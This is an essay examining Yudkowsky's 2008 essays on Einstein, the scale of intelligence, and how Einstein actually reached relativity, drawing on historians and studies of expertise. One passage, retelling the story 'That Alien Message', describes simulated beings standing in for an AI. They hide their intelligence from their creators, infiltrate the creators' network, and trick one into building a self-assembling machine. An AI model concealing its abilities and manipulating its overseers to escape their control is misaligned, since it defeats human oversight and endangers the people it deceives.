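# "Einstein's Superpowers" and "My Childhood Role Model": Yudkowsky on genius and the scale of intelligence

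## What are the two essays, and why is Einstein in both?

In May 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and artificial intelligence researcher, published two short essays on how people think about Albert Einstein. *My Childhood Role Model*, published on 23 May, argues that Einstein is nowhere near the top of the range of possible minds. *Einstein's Superpowers*, published on 30 May, argues that Einstein was a gifted man whose work other people can understand, and that he had no special destiny.

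Yudkowsky, born in 1979, attended neither high school nor college and founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He wrote the essays for Overcoming Bias, which began in November 2006 as a group blog on how to bring beliefs closer to reality, according to its *About* page. He and Robin Hanson wrote most of the posts. Yudkowsky posted daily from August 2007 to May 2009, as he recalls on his website's *Overcoming Bias* page, and moved his old posts to a new site, LessWrong, to provide its first content. Readers there call them the Sequences because he grouped them into series to be read in order. In 2015 his institute published more than 300 of them as an ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*.

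The two essays are next to each other in the book, but on the blog a week of posts about Mach's principle and "timeless physics" came between them. Both belong to the end of a long series on quantum physics and on how scientists ought to weigh evidence. Einstein keeps turning up because he was Yudkowsky's best human example of someone who got far on little evidence, the subject of the post "Einstein's Speed" on 21 May. After praising him as the best of the humans, Yudkowsky set out to stop his readers from taking the best human for the limit of what a mind can do, beginning with a piece of fiction.

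### "That Alien Message"

*That Alien Message*, published on 22 May, takes place on an Earth where gene selection has raised the average IQ to 140. Test makers scale IQ so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and is the square root of the average squared distance from the average score. On the bell-shaped normal curve, about two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average, and about one in 740 lies more than three above it. About one real person in 260 scores 140 or higher, which is at least 2.7 standard deviations above the average.

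A single score makes sense only because people who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as spatial puzzles. The g factor (g for "general") is the common component statisticians extract from those correlated scores, and an IQ score is an estimate of it. Since g comes from differences among people who took the same tests, it compares people only with one another and has no zero point from which to measure a chimpanzee.

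Yudkowsky supposes that one person in a million in our world is a potential Einstein, and in the story he makes it one in a thousand. The story's figure is modest. On a normal curve, about one person in a million has an IQ above 171, and if the whole curve moved up by 40 points and kept its shape, about one in fifty would. (Nobody has good data on the curve that far out, and there is more to being an Einstein than a test score.) In a population the size of the real Earth's, one in a thousand would still mean several million potential Einsteins, though Yudkowsky writes of "thousands" the next day.

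Then stars begin to flicker. Once a second, one star grows brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256, timed so that the pattern makes sense only from Earth. People read the changes as bits. The flickering stops after about six weeks and 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, which is half a megabyte, or one smallish photograph. The bits fall into groups of 32, and each group resembles its neighbours and the group 512 places away, so the analysts conclude that the groups form a grid, some kind of picture. After years of work two theories remain. The grid is either a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one kind and two of another, or a cellular automaton, a pattern that evolves step by step under a fixed rule.

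A second grid arrives ten years after the first. Its first 128 bits rule out the automaton theories, but they fit well with small movements of objects in the five-dimensional space. Physicists work out equations of motion. The third grid arrives ten years later and forces a major revision, and by the fifth, the grids look almost exactly as the physicists expect.

Much later the senders try to teach humanity the word for "rock". Humanity realizes that the senders are slow and not very bright, and that it is living in a simulation on one of their computers. The humans, who represent the AI in this story, hide how clever they are, talk their way into the aliens' network, learn the aliens' physics and biochemistry, and trick one of them into mixing the ingredients of a self-assembling machine. All this takes three of the aliens' days and half a billion human years, a ratio of about sixty billion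 to one.

Yudkowsky explains in *My Childhood Role Model* why he used a civilisation for this rather than a machine in a box. If he had described a superintelligence looking through a webcam, readers would have asked how it could know how to interpret a flat picture. A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically all kinds of thinking, but he thinks people who hear the word picture a ghost that knows only what someone has told it. They assume the ghost is stuck because nobody has told it about pictures, and they do not apply even their own creativity to the problem. When physicists and cryptographers have decades to spend on the same problem, readers start looking for patterns too.

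A drawback of the device is that it mixes several advantages together. The people in the story are cleverer than we are on average, there are billions of them, they have ten years for each frame, and they already know calculus, geometry and a working physics. Yudkowsky answers the last point within the story, saying that mathematicians who had never seen a three-dimensional scene projected onto a flat surface would still have invented vector spaces and projections. On whether a single mind could match a civilisation, he calculates that if an important insight takes no more than five minutes, a month of sixteen-hour waking days has room for 5,760 of them. He concedes that humans cannot use themselves so efficiently, and attributes this to evolution having shaped their brains for hunting deer and arguing over the meat. The figure is an upper limit based on the time available, and it does not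 show that any mind could have that many insights.

He concludes that Einstein did not come within "a million light-years" of using his sensory data efficiently. He measures this against a theoretical limit. One new bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, so a full grid allows at most about 4.2 million halvings, and fewer if the message repeats itself. An ideal reasoner would reach this limit with Solomonoff induction, a mathematical scheme that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express. It gives a program *n* bits long a starting weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler hypotheses count for more, and then updates the weights by Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities from evidence. The scheme needs infinite computing power, but Yudkowsky claims only that the limit is far above anything humans do, including the humans in the story.

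He then adds a much bolder example, writing that a "Bayesian superintelligence" with a webcam would have general relativity under consideration as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as the favourite. In April 2023 titotal, a computational physicist, disputed this in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* The essay allows that a few frames might reveal solid objects, three dimensions and even acceleration, but argues that gravity as a force between masses would be much harder to detect. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with about two trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple some ten billion times harder. The camera would record things falling side by side at the same rate and not towards each other. A camera on an accelerating spaceship would record the same thing, and that explanation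 needs no unseen mass 25 orders of magnitude larger than anything in view. Relativity's corrections to Newton are smaller still. The frames titotal showed readers were computer graphics, made by software that does not model relativity.

titotal's case is convincing against the claim that an apple could give a mind any reason to favour general relativity. It fits within limits that Yudkowsky had himself listed, since he grants that a bit carries no information about a quantity with which it has no correlation, and at webcam resolution the correlation is as good as nil. The story even contains an illustration of titotal's point: ten years of thought by millions of Einsteins could not eliminate the automaton theory, and a couple of minutes of fresh data did. A looser reading of the apple passage, on which the machine merely writes down Einstein's equations among many others, survives, but titotal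 considers it too weak to be interesting. The summary on LessWrong's wiki, which the site's rerun of *That Alien Message* reprints, retreats to something more defensible, that one or two frames could yield "principles on the order of Galilean gravity", meaning constant acceleration.

None of this shows that Einstein is at the top of the scale of intelligence. titotal agrees that an AI given the same experiments physicists had could reach their results far faster. The dispute is over how much can be worked out by thinking, without new observations. The argument of *My Childhood Role Model* does not depend on the apple example.

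### An ideal that never lived

*My Childhood Role Model* opens with a scale of intelligence. Yudkowsky places a "village idiot" almost next to Einstein on it, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter protested. The rest of the essay is about what a person should aim at. Yudkowsky quotes the statesman Carl Schurz, who compared ideals to stars that sailors steer by but cannot touch. Yudkowsky replies that following a star gets you, at best, to the star. Someone whose ideals are all human beings, especially dead ones, has limited himself to what people have already accomplished, and he will feel that outdoing Einstein is like insulting royalty. Yudkowsky adds that Einstein would not have got far by asking whether he was allowed to do better than Newton.

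Yudkowsky also argues that each generation inherits better assumptions and habits of thought than the last, usually without noticing, so a living person starts with advantages that a dead hero lacked. His example is Einstein's talk of an impersonal God, which he considers nonsense and takes as a sign that Einstein reasoned less well outside his own field. He says this thought feels less like sacrilege to someone who has at least one imaginary "galactic supermind" to compare with Einstein.

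At twelve, Yudkowsky came across the idea of a Jupiter Brain, a computer the size of a planet. When he later set out to become a better reasoner, he measured himself against an imagined AI, and he writes that Einstein was never the ideal that inspired him. He admires Einstein for doing physics with a brain that evolution had built for other purposes, which he compares to building the fastest car ever made out of jelly.

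Yudkowsky cautions that he is generalising from fictional evidence, which means treating events in stories as if someone had observed them. Planet-sized minds come from novels, which are no evidence that such minds can exist. He still suspects that science fiction helps people think about the future, because it loosens the assumption that the world has always contained humans and always will.

The other, more fundamental caution is that when a person imagines what a superintelligence would say, "it is only your own mind talking." Mentor of Arisia, a vastly wise being in the novels of E. E. "Doc" Smith, could be no wiser than Smith. Unlike the star a sailor steers by, an imagined ideal changes with the person imagining it, so someone who guesses wrong goes astray. Yudkowsky reports that his own dream both helped and harmed him to some degree.

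The second caution also applies to "That Alien Message". Yudkowsky says its contents are what occurred to him when he first sat down to the problem, and he infers that a real superintelligence would do better. That inference is reasonable, but he also invented the message and made it one that his characters could solve. As advice, the argument about role models is supported by little more than the remark about Newton and his own mixed experience. It may still be good advice for some people, but it can't show how far above Einstein the scale of intelligence extends.

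### Two claims about one man

In *Einstein's Superpowers*, Yudkowsky criticizes a different mistake, which is speaking of Einstein as though he were a different kind of being, so that hoping to outdo him is like claiming a royal birthright. Yudkowsky thinks people make this mistake because they confuse Einstein's fame with his research potential, the capacity for making discoveries that he had before anyone had heard of him. He argues that the young Einstein had no aura of destiny, so someone who met him then would have seen just another brilliant young man.

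"Einstein's Superpowers" denies that Einstein was a different kind of being from other people, and "My Childhood Role Model" denies that he marks the top of the scale of intelligence. A reader could accept either claim and reject the other. Einstein might have been the same kind of being as everyone else and still have come close to the best that any mind can do, or he might have been a different kind and still have fallen far short of what a machine could reach. Yudkowsky uses both claims against reverence for Einstein, which he thinks discourages people from attempting hard problems and makes "as smart as Einstein" sound like the natural place for an AI to stop.

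The two essays are in some tension. In *My Childhood Role Model*, the differences between Einstein and the village idiot are "engine tweaks", minor changes to a shared design. In *Einstein's Superpowers*, Yudkowsky grants that in the modern world not everyone has the potential to be Einstein. He writes that geniuses are "rare, but not all that rare", and he refuses to call Einstein an ordinary man whom the media oversold. If potential Einsteins really are one in a million, several thousand of them were alive in 2008, so Einstein's potential was not unique, though nearly everyone lacks it. One commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Einstein's Superpowers* guessed that Einstein's g, or general intelligence, was similarly rare, between one in a million and one in ten million, and thought that beyond that level other factors determine who becomes an Einstein. A reader of LessWrong's rerun of the essay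 was more pessimistic. He concluded that below some threshold of intelligence Einstein-level work is close to impossible, however hard a person tries, and that losing his reverence for Einstein would bring him no nearer to it.

Both positions can be true if a small difference in how two people's brains are built produces a very large difference in what they can discover. Yudkowsky doesn't quantify either difference in these essays.

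## Was Einstein's ability something others could learn?

In *Einstein's Superpowers*, Yudkowsky says people confuse Einstein's fame with his research potential partly because they tend to explain actions by character when circumstances might explain them as well. Einstein is the physicist whose name even the general public remembers, so people assume he always had a potential "as rare as his fame".

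Cranks claim to have the same potential as Einstein. The Crackpot Index, a joke scoring system by the mathematical physicist John Baez, gives them 10 points for each favourable comparison of themselves to Einstein and 30 for suggesting that Einstein in his later years was groping towards their ideas. Yudkowsky thinks cranks make these comparisons because they believe Einstein had magic powers and want to claim the same powers. He sees the same belief in people who are shocked when a bright young physicist hopes to do better than Einstein. Both groups treat Einstein as sacred and disagree only about who else may be. If ability is an ordinary quality, others can judge the young physicist's claim like any other.

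Yudkowsky suspects that Einstein would have been another forgotten prodigy if he had picked a minor problem, approached it from the wrong angle, given up early or been beaten to the solution by someone else. Picking an important problem is hard because people tend to name the first one that comes to mind (his examples are global warming and string theory), while the ones that matter often look impossible until someone has worked on them for years. Finding a new angle is hard too, because most people either dislike novelty or like it too much. The work then takes years, and society does little to support it.

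The point about fame is sound, but it only removes a bad reason for thinking that Einstein's potential was unique. It gives no reason to think such potential is common, and Yudkowsky grants that it isn't. As a transhumanist, someone who wants to use technology to extend human abilities, he sees the shortage of potential Einsteins as a problem people could fix. He also has a stake in the argument, since he writes that he has an important problem of his own and a way to approach it, and that people keep asking to see his "aura of destiny".

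### Seeing through Einstein

Yudkowsky once held Einstein in the same awe, and says he lost it by reading *The End of Time* (1999) by Julian Barbour, a British physicist who argues that time is not a basic feature of the world. Barbour sets out the arguments about space and motion that Einstein inherited, including those of Ernst Mach, a nineteenth-century physicist who held that only motion relative to other bodies is real. Given that background, Einstein's steps seemed to Yudkowsky like ones a person could take. Barbour also points to a place where he thinks Einstein failed to apply his own methods and missed the key insight, which briefly shocked Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thought Barbour was also implying that readers might manage it too if they looked at how Einstein worked, but he later added a note that Barbour had not written this.

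Yudkowsky calls this "seeing through" Einstein, and he thinks a person has to earn it. Someone who says Einstein is mundane while his work still looks like magic to them has learned nothing, just as saying that consciousness must reduce to neurons doesn't explain consciousness.

Following a discovery is much easier than making one, though. A commenter on the original post remembered being in awe of the best student in a first-year physics class until they worked through problems together and the student thought out loud. The commenter saw no magic in any of the steps, only thinking, but still couldn't do physics the way the student did.

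### A method for guessing laws

Nine days earlier, in *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky had described how he understood Einstein's reasoning. In his account, Einstein began by believing that a person shut in a room should have no way to tell how fast the room is moving, and that a speed nobody can detect has no place in the laws of physics. Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism seemed to need such a speed, because they give light a single fixed speed with no stated reference point. Einstein rewrote physics to use only relative speeds, which gave him special relativity.

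Then he tried to do the same for acceleration. He knew that the mass that makes a body hard to push always exactly equals the mass that gravity pulls on. If this is no coincidence, gravity must be a kind of inertia, and the Earth must be following the nearest thing to a straight line through a spacetime that the Sun has curved. The new law also had to agree with special relativity and conserve energy and momentum. Einstein spent several years learning the mathematics of curved spaces, then wrote down the simplest theory that had the properties he wanted.

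Yudkowsky argues that Einstein used the other laws of physics as data, along with observations of gravity. Few observations bore directly on what was wrong with Newton's gravity. The main one was that Mercury's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, moves round slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. Countless equations could account for that one number, which is why picking the right one looks like magic. But Einstein had learned from the other laws what physical laws tend to be like, which Yudkowsky calls the "character of physical law", and this ruled out most of the candidates before he looked at Mercury. In terms of probability, he had learned which hypotheses deserved a high starting weight.

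If that is how Einstein did it, other people could presumably practise it. Yudkowsky suggests training on problems with little evidence whose answers become known later, such as small prediction markets, though he calls this speculation. He also warns that people remember whoever reached the truth first, which favours those who guessed from little evidence and happened to be right. A commenter asked what percentage of the scientists who tried Einstein's method had been right, but nobody in the discussion had a figure. Yudkowsky argues that Einstein wasn't just lucky, because there are too many possible theories to hit the right one by chance and Einstein succeeded several times in a row.

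Yudkowsky doubts that a potential world-class genius needs a g factor rarer than one in a million. Among the 6.7 billion people alive in 2008, 6,700 would meet that standard, so he writes of "at least six thousand potential Einsteins". But he introduces one in a million as a "random number", and the conclusion depends entirely on it. At one in a hundred million, there would have been 67. Many of the 6,700 would also have been children, or adults who never had a chance to study physics, so bad choices of problem need not be the main reason the world has so few Einsteins.

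### What the historians found

John Norton, a historian of physics at the University of Pittsburgh, has spent many hours studying the private notebook in which Einstein prepared general relativity. He agrees with Yudkowsky that Einstein's ability wasn't magic. In *How Did Einstein Think?*, Norton (2007) points out that Einstein read the same journals as other physicists and worked mainly with a notepad and a pen. Einstein did have flashes of insight, but each came after long preparation.

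Norton (2016), in *How Einstein Did Not Discover*, gives special relativity as an example. Einstein recalled that it took him "seven and more years". He spent most of them trying to change the theory of electricity and magnetism so that it no longer needed an ether, a medium at absolute rest through which light was supposed to travel. In one attempt that came close, light always left its source at the same speed relative to the source, like a ball thrown from a train, but Einstein could not make this fit the rest of the theory. In the last few weeks he saw that he could leave the equations alone and change his ideas about time. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz had already introduced "local time" as a mathematical aid, and Einstein realized that it was the time a moving observer's clocks would show. He wrote the paper in five or six weeks.

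However, Norton also attacks the myth that Einstein succeeded by asking childish questions and ignoring the technical literature, which would mean that "you do not have to know much" to be the next Einstein. The new idea about time was outrageous, and Einstein could trust it because he had spent years finding out that nothing else worked.

General relativity took about as long. In 1907 Einstein realized that a person in free fall does not feel his own weight. Conversely, he reasoned, a physicist who wakes up in a closed box and sees everything he drops fall at the same rate cannot tell whether the box is standing in a gravitational field or accelerating through empty space. (Yudkowsky's version, in which one cannot tell whether the room or the rest of the universe is accelerating, is closer to Mach.) Einstein then worked systematically, listing the requirements his equations had to meet and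 searching for equations that met them.

In 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published the wrong equations. Historians call this theory the *Entwurf*, German for "outline", after the paper's title. According to Norton, Einstein repaired the theory after nearly three years of hesitation and doubt, using equations he had almost adopted before 1913 but rejected because he thought they conflicted with known physics.

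In "Einstein's Speed", Yudkowsky writes that Einstein worked through several years of pure thought without making an error that only new data could have corrected. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in the comments that Einstein had taken a long detour from 1913 to 1915, and that one of the main reasons he came back was a prediction for Mercury that was too small by a factor of two. Yudkowsky replied, "Correction accepted."

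In a letter to the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld of 28 November 1915, Einstein gave three reasons for losing faith in the *Entwurf* equations. They failed for a rotating frame of reference, they gave Mercury's perihelion an extra motion of 18 seconds of arc per century when astronomers had measured about 45, and the argument he had used to derive them did not uniquely determine them. The first and third problems can be discovered by reasoning alone. Einstein had also known about the Mercury error since 1913, when he and his friend Michele Besso calculated the figure, and had kept the theory anyway. But Aaronson is right that data helped him abandon the equations, and Yudkowsky was wrong to think that Einstein used Mercury only at the end.

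Another commenter pointed out that Einstein had been wrong about starlight too. In 1911 he predicted that the Sun would bend it by half the amount that general relativity gives. Expeditions set out to test this at the eclipses of 1912 and 1914, but rain, cloud and the outbreak of war stopped them. By the time anyone had usable photographs, Einstein had corrected the figure.

These errors weaken the claim that Einstein needed almost no data, but they support the argument of "Einstein's Superpowers". He published the wrong equations, defended them for two years and then returned to an idea he had rejected, and other scientists will recognize that experience.

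### Practice and early promise

If persistence separates Einstein from other brilliant people, hours of work might explain much of the difference between experts and everyone else. The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson and two colleagues argued in 1993 that they do, provided the hours go into deliberate practice, meaning structured activities designed specifically to improve performance. Macnamara et al. (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, tested this by pooling 88 studies with 11,135 participants. The average correlation between accumulated practice and performance was 0.35. Squaring it gives 12 percent, the share of the variance in people's performance that is associated with differences in practice. The share was highest in games, at 26 percent, followed by music at 21 percent and sports at 18 percent. It was only 4 percent in education and below 1 percent in the professions.

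Professions are the closest of these to physics, but that result rests on only seven correlations and 321 people. Ericsson and Kyle Harwell later went through the same studies, kept only those that met a stricter definition of practice, corrected for measurement error and got more than 50 percent, according to *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, a reply to Macnamara and Hambrick. But Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated Ericsson's 1993 study of violinists with better safeguards against bias and did not reproduce its core finding. Practice clearly matters, but in most domains it leaves a lot unexplained. The unexplained part includes luck, teaching, motivation and the choice of what to work on, as well as talent. None of these studies measured whether a scientist had picked a good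 problem.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth examines the role of ability. It began in 1971 as a planned 50-year study of more than 5,000 people in five groups. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* describes the design. Researchers selected four of the groups by giving twelve- and thirteen-year-olds the SAT, a test meant for much older students, because tests for their own age are too easy to distinguish the very able from the exceptional. The fifth group consists of outstanding American graduate students in science and technology. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* reports that gifted students in long-term studies, of which this is the best known, can earn doctorates, patents, publications and tenure at two to eight times the general rate. The review also reports no apparent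 threshold above which more aptitude stops mattering.

That last finding counts against Yudkowsky's view that thousands of people are clever enough, and that problem choice and persistence determine which of them succeed. If more aptitude helps even at the highest levels, the cleverest of those thousands have an advantage over the rest. The evidence is weak at the extreme, though, because a study of 5,000 people contains at most a handful with one-in-a-million ability. Clever children also tend to get better teaching, which may account for some of their success.

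The newest evidence is about whether future stars stand out early. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 datasets on 34,839 top adult performers in science, music, sport, chess and other fields, and found that early and later top performers are mostly different people. In sport, 82 percent of international-level juniors never reached that level as adults, and 72 percent of international-level adults had not reached it as juniors. Only about one in eight of the people in either group belong to both, so Güllich and colleagues call the two groups nearly 90 percent different.

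This is less dramatic than it sounds. Using data from the precocious youth study, they also report that the top 1 percent of children in cognitive tests and the top 5 percent of earners in their mid-thirties are 99 percent different people. But the second group is five times the size of the first, so the measure would give 80 percent even if every clever child became a top earner. Early success is a strong sign of later success. Junior internationals have about 49 times the odds of other young athletes of becoming senior internationals, but there are so few of them that most adult champions were never junior internationals.

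The results for scientists are closer to Einstein's case. The review includes a comparison of 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry with 1,595 nominees who never won. Early in their careers, the future laureates had less impact, measured by citations. In Germany, laureates were less likely than winners of the country's highest science award to have held a scholarship as students, and they took longer to reach their first professorship. They had also studied and worked in more fields. For science as a whole, the difference in breadth between laureates and other prizewinners was moderate, at 0.58 standard deviations.

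The reversal doesn't show that a slow start helps. Michel Nivard, quoted in Punditokraterne's Danish blog post *Selektions bias* (2025), argues that it is a "mechanical consequence of selection". Suppose that people get into the elite through some combination of early brilliance and later strengths. Anyone who got in after a slow start must then have unusual later strengths, so within the elite a slow start goes with a higher peak, even if early brilliance helps everybody. Güllich and colleagues had anticipated a version of this complaint, and answered that familiar statistical artifacts could not turn a positive relationship into a negative one. The preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* shows that selection can do this, using simulations and data from chess and athletics.

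Yudkowsky claims that the young Einstein would have struck people as merely brilliant. This fits well with the evidence that future laureates did not outshine their strongest colleagues, and the claim doesn't depend on why they didn't.

### Did he choose well because he was clever?

One of the first commenters on "Einstein's Superpowers" made the best objection to it. Yudkowsky lists things that could have gone wrong for Einstein, but Einstein's own ability may be why they didn't. He may have been clever enough to see which problems mattered, find the right method, recover from his wrong turns and know that it was worth persisting. If so, making good choices is part of being a genius, and a less gifted person would lack the ability to follow advice such as "choose an important problem".

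The objection is partly right. Norton credits Einstein with a keen instinct for which of the many experimental reports were revealing, and nobody knows how much of that instinct can be taught. Yudkowsky offers no evidence that Einstein's choices were independent of his intelligence.

Einstein's later life suggests that intelligence and a good angle of attack are at least partly independent. Norton observes that virtually all of Einstein's lasting achievements came before he was 40. The struggle with the *Entwurf* had convinced him to look for mathematical simplicity, though Norton thinks his successes had come from physical insight. He spent much of the rest of his life looking for a single theory of gravity and electromagnetism, and failed. He was still highly intelligent, and he had an important problem and the stubbornness to pursue it for decades. Age may be part of the explanation, but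 so is a poor angle of attack, which his intelligence did not prevent. Methods can also spread to people who could not have invented them, as calculus did, so others can learn to do habitually what one person was clever enough to choose.

Later in 2008 Yudkowsky wrote about his own limits in *The Level Above Mine*. A friend had said that E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who wrote a celebrated book on probability, came across like a thousand-year-old vampire, since vampires in fantasy grow more powerful with age. Yudkowsky asked whether he came across that way too, and the friend said no. He also asked Marcello Herreshoff whether he had met anyone with substantially more natural intelligence than Yudkowsky, and Herreshoff named the mathematician John Conway. Yudkowsky considered several explanations for this answer, including that Conway was better than him in every respect. He accepted that his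 native talent might never be enough to reach Jaynes's level. He declined to console himself with the thought that he could do important things anyway, because he said he knew it didn't work that way.

In a follow-up, *Above-Average AI Scientists*, Yudkowsky recalls having trouble explaining to an eager volunteer with a master's degree in chemistry that the volunteer "didn't have a hope" of contributing to research on safe AI.

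This is far from telling people to stop asking for an aura of destiny, but the two are compatible. Yudkowsky denies that Einstein belonged to a separate order of beings, but he can still believe that people have many different levels of ability. When a commenter brought up the mathematician Richard Hamming, who urged scientists to work on important problems, Yudkowsky replied that it is easy to talk about the importance of effort if you happen to be Hamming. He compared talent to the ante in poker, the stake a player must put down before getting any cards. People who can afford the ante may talk about how little it counts for and how much depends on playing well. On that view, the advice in "Einstein's Superpowers" is for people who already have the necessary talent.

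In "The Level Above Mine", Yudkowsky observes that people cannot tell apart levels of ability too far above their own, and guesses that levels more than about one standard deviation up begin to blur together. If so, a reader who feels he has seen through Einstein's mystique has a weak basis for judging how far above him Einstein was.

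## How close together are the village idiot and Einstein?

Yudkowsky often drew an intelligence scale when he lectured, and *My Childhood Role Model* contains three versions, each a horizontal line without units. The everyday version has "village idiot" at the left end and "Einstein" at the right, because people deal socially only with other people, and those are the lowest and highest minds they meet. In Yudkowsky's own version, mouse, chimp, village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end, with the last two almost touching, and the line continues far to the right. The third version comes from the researcher Carl Shulman's observation about how some academics who discuss transhumanism seem to think. Mouse, chimp, village idiot, average human, college professor, transhuman (a person improved by technology) and Einstein are evenly spaced on it.

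Douglas Hofstadter, who won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and was one of Yudkowsky's childhood heroes, preferred something like the evenly spaced version. Both men spoke at the Singularity Summit, a one-day meeting at Stanford in May 2006 about the prospect of minds greater than ours. Hofstadter said Yudkowsky's diagram seemed wrong to him and thought Einstein should be "way off on the right." Yudkowsky was speechless. Because he expected to find a planet-sized computer on the right, he attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap.

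Yudkowsky gives no reason for Hofstadter's remark. One commenter guessed that it was about drawing conventions, since the line became dotted at some point and Hofstadter may have wanted the greatest mind known to exist to stand there. In *Is the singularity near?* (2006), a report from the summit, a blogger counts Hofstadter among the "less hostile" skeptics and thinks his best point was that the whole discussion needed more rigour.

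Hofstadter's much later remarks suggest another explanation. In June 2023 he told the podcaster Amy Jo Kim, in *Doug Hofstadter*, that when he first thought about AI, around 1960, he expected machines to take hundreds of years to get anywhere near the human mind. He saw no reason in principle why they couldn't match it, but he never imagined that they would surpass it. Someone with that view would have little reason to extend the line far to the right of Einstein.

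By the time of the interview, Hofstadter had changed his mind. He told Kim that AI systems might very soon be far more intelligent than people, and would become as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. Part of him expected this within five years and part of him within twenty. He found the prospect terrifying and thought about it every day. According to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a post by the writer Gwern, the change was less sudden than it looked, because he had been saying such things in private since at least 2014. He didn't return to the diagram, but his comparison with cockroaches groups everyone from the village idiot to Einstein together, much as Yudkowsky had.

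### Alike in design, with room above

Yudkowsky's diagram combines two claims, that human minds are close together in design and that there is a lot of room above Einstein. Neither implies the other. For example, racing bicycles are nearly identical in design, but they are also close to the best that anyone can build for a human rider.

Yudkowsky argues from anatomy that human minds are close in design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex (for planning), a hippocampus (for memory) and a cerebellum (for coordinating movement), and only minor genetic differences separate them. But a chimp has all three parts too, and so does a mouse, as a commenter pointed out, so sharing them doesn't show that the village idiot is nearer to Einstein than to a chimp. Ancestry is better evidence. The human and chimp lineages separated six or seven million years ago, while all living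 people belong to one interbreeding species, so Yudkowsky is almost certainly right about the distances in brain design.

Yudkowsky's main argument that minds could be smarter than Einstein is that the human brain is badly suited to science, because evolution shaped it for other work. A person needs full concentration and trillions of firings at the connections between nerve cells to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper, while a pocket calculator does it instantly. His figure of 5,760 insights a month doesn't support this argument, because it only counts the time available.

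The multiplication example is more useful, because it suggests that a brain has far more computing power than its owner can apply to a problem. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2017), in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, compares this to a child whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft, a game of building with blocks. She builds a calculator out of blocks for her homework, but it does only a couple of operations a second, however fast the computer is. Similarly, a brain solves difficult equations of motion whenever its owner catches a ball, yet most people can't multiply two-digit numbers in their heads. Calculating prodigies may simply have better access to computing power that everyone has.

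A mind with full access would be superb at arithmetic, but it is harder to say how much better it would be at physics. On some problems the work grows so quickly that extra speed helps little. For example, a standard method for checking whether any of N numbers add up to a given total takes about 2^(N/2) steps, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about twenty more numbers in the same time. If finding laws of nature were like that, a mind with a million times Einstein's computing power might be only modestly ahead of him. But Einstein plainly didn't search through every possible theory, so there are shortcuts, and a better mind might find better ones.

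A later comment gave a stronger argument that there is room for intelligence well above the human level. If humans were much cleverer than they needed to be to develop technology, their ancestors would have developed it long ago, so humans are probably only a little above the minimum. The commenter allowed for some slack, because once brains were good enough, people could pass on and build up knowledge without further changes to their brains. This is a good reason to doubt that typical people are near the top of the scale, but it applies to Einstein only if he is close to them, which Hofstadter denied. In chess and Go, at least, there is clearly room above the best humans, because machines play far better than any human champion.

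### What the distance measures

In a 2008 comment on the essay, Anna Salamon, who later co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, pointed out that minds could be graphed by how much effort it takes to design them or by how much they can accomplish, such as solving complex problems or inventing technology. In design effort, the gap between chimps and humans is obviously far larger than any gap between humans, because the genetic differences took so much longer to evolve. This is less obvious for accomplishment, especially if we measure gaps by subtraction rather than by ratio.

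Yudkowsky called this a fair point but doubted that the two graphs would differ as much as the commenters seemed to think. He noted that anyone can make the gap between Einstein and the village idiot as large as they like by picking a measure such as the number of times a mind has invented general relativity. He asked whether Einstein would be so far ahead on a scale that seemed natural to a chimp or to a vastly superior machine.

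Yudkowsky also said his subject was the "generator" that produces accomplishments, not the accomplishments themselves. He imagined two Einsteins, clones with the same education up to age 23 and many of the same ideas. One is thrown into a lunatic asylum, while the other is free to do physics and write letters. On a graph of historical accomplishments, the free Einstein looks much more intelligent, although the two have the same mind.

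This rules out fame as a measure, but Salamon had asked what a mind can accomplish, and both clones can accomplish the same things. Even if everyone had a fair chance to do physics, Einstein might still be enormously ahead of the village idiot, because a small improvement in the generator can greatly improve what it produces. Open problems in physics are by definition ones that very clever people have failed to solve, so a slight difference in cleverness may determine whether someone solves several of them or none.

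The commenter bob unwin9 attributed the difference to deliberate reasoning. Einstein and the village idiot both learned a language without lessons, understand what other people want and believe, and know roughly how objects move. Chimps lack much of this. But people who have mastered tools such as scientific method and logical argument may be far better at conscious thought. bob unwin9 guessed that such people do more good reasoning in half an hour than an average person does in a lifetime, and then that they do as much in a day as the village idiot does in six months. These guesses imply ratios of over a million to one and about 180 to one, so neither is a reliable measurement. The distinction between deliberate reasoning and the abilities nearly everyone shares is still sensible. It also means that part of Einstein's lead came from culture, which an AI can learn from too.

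Yudkowsky's other reply to Salamon was a thought experiment. A virus kills so many people with high IQs that the IQ curve moves down by one standard deviation, and the next generation has a right-hand tail of the usual shape. The world would still have physicists, he argued. Some would be people who would have managed a McDonald's in the old world, but who in this one were treated as bright from an early age and trained at universities. In a much cleverer world, Einstein might have been the slow child in class and ended up as a janitor. Yudkowsky usually tells the story with the moral "You are a Homo sapiens, not a lion", meaning that intelligence is a person's greatest strength even if other people have more of it.

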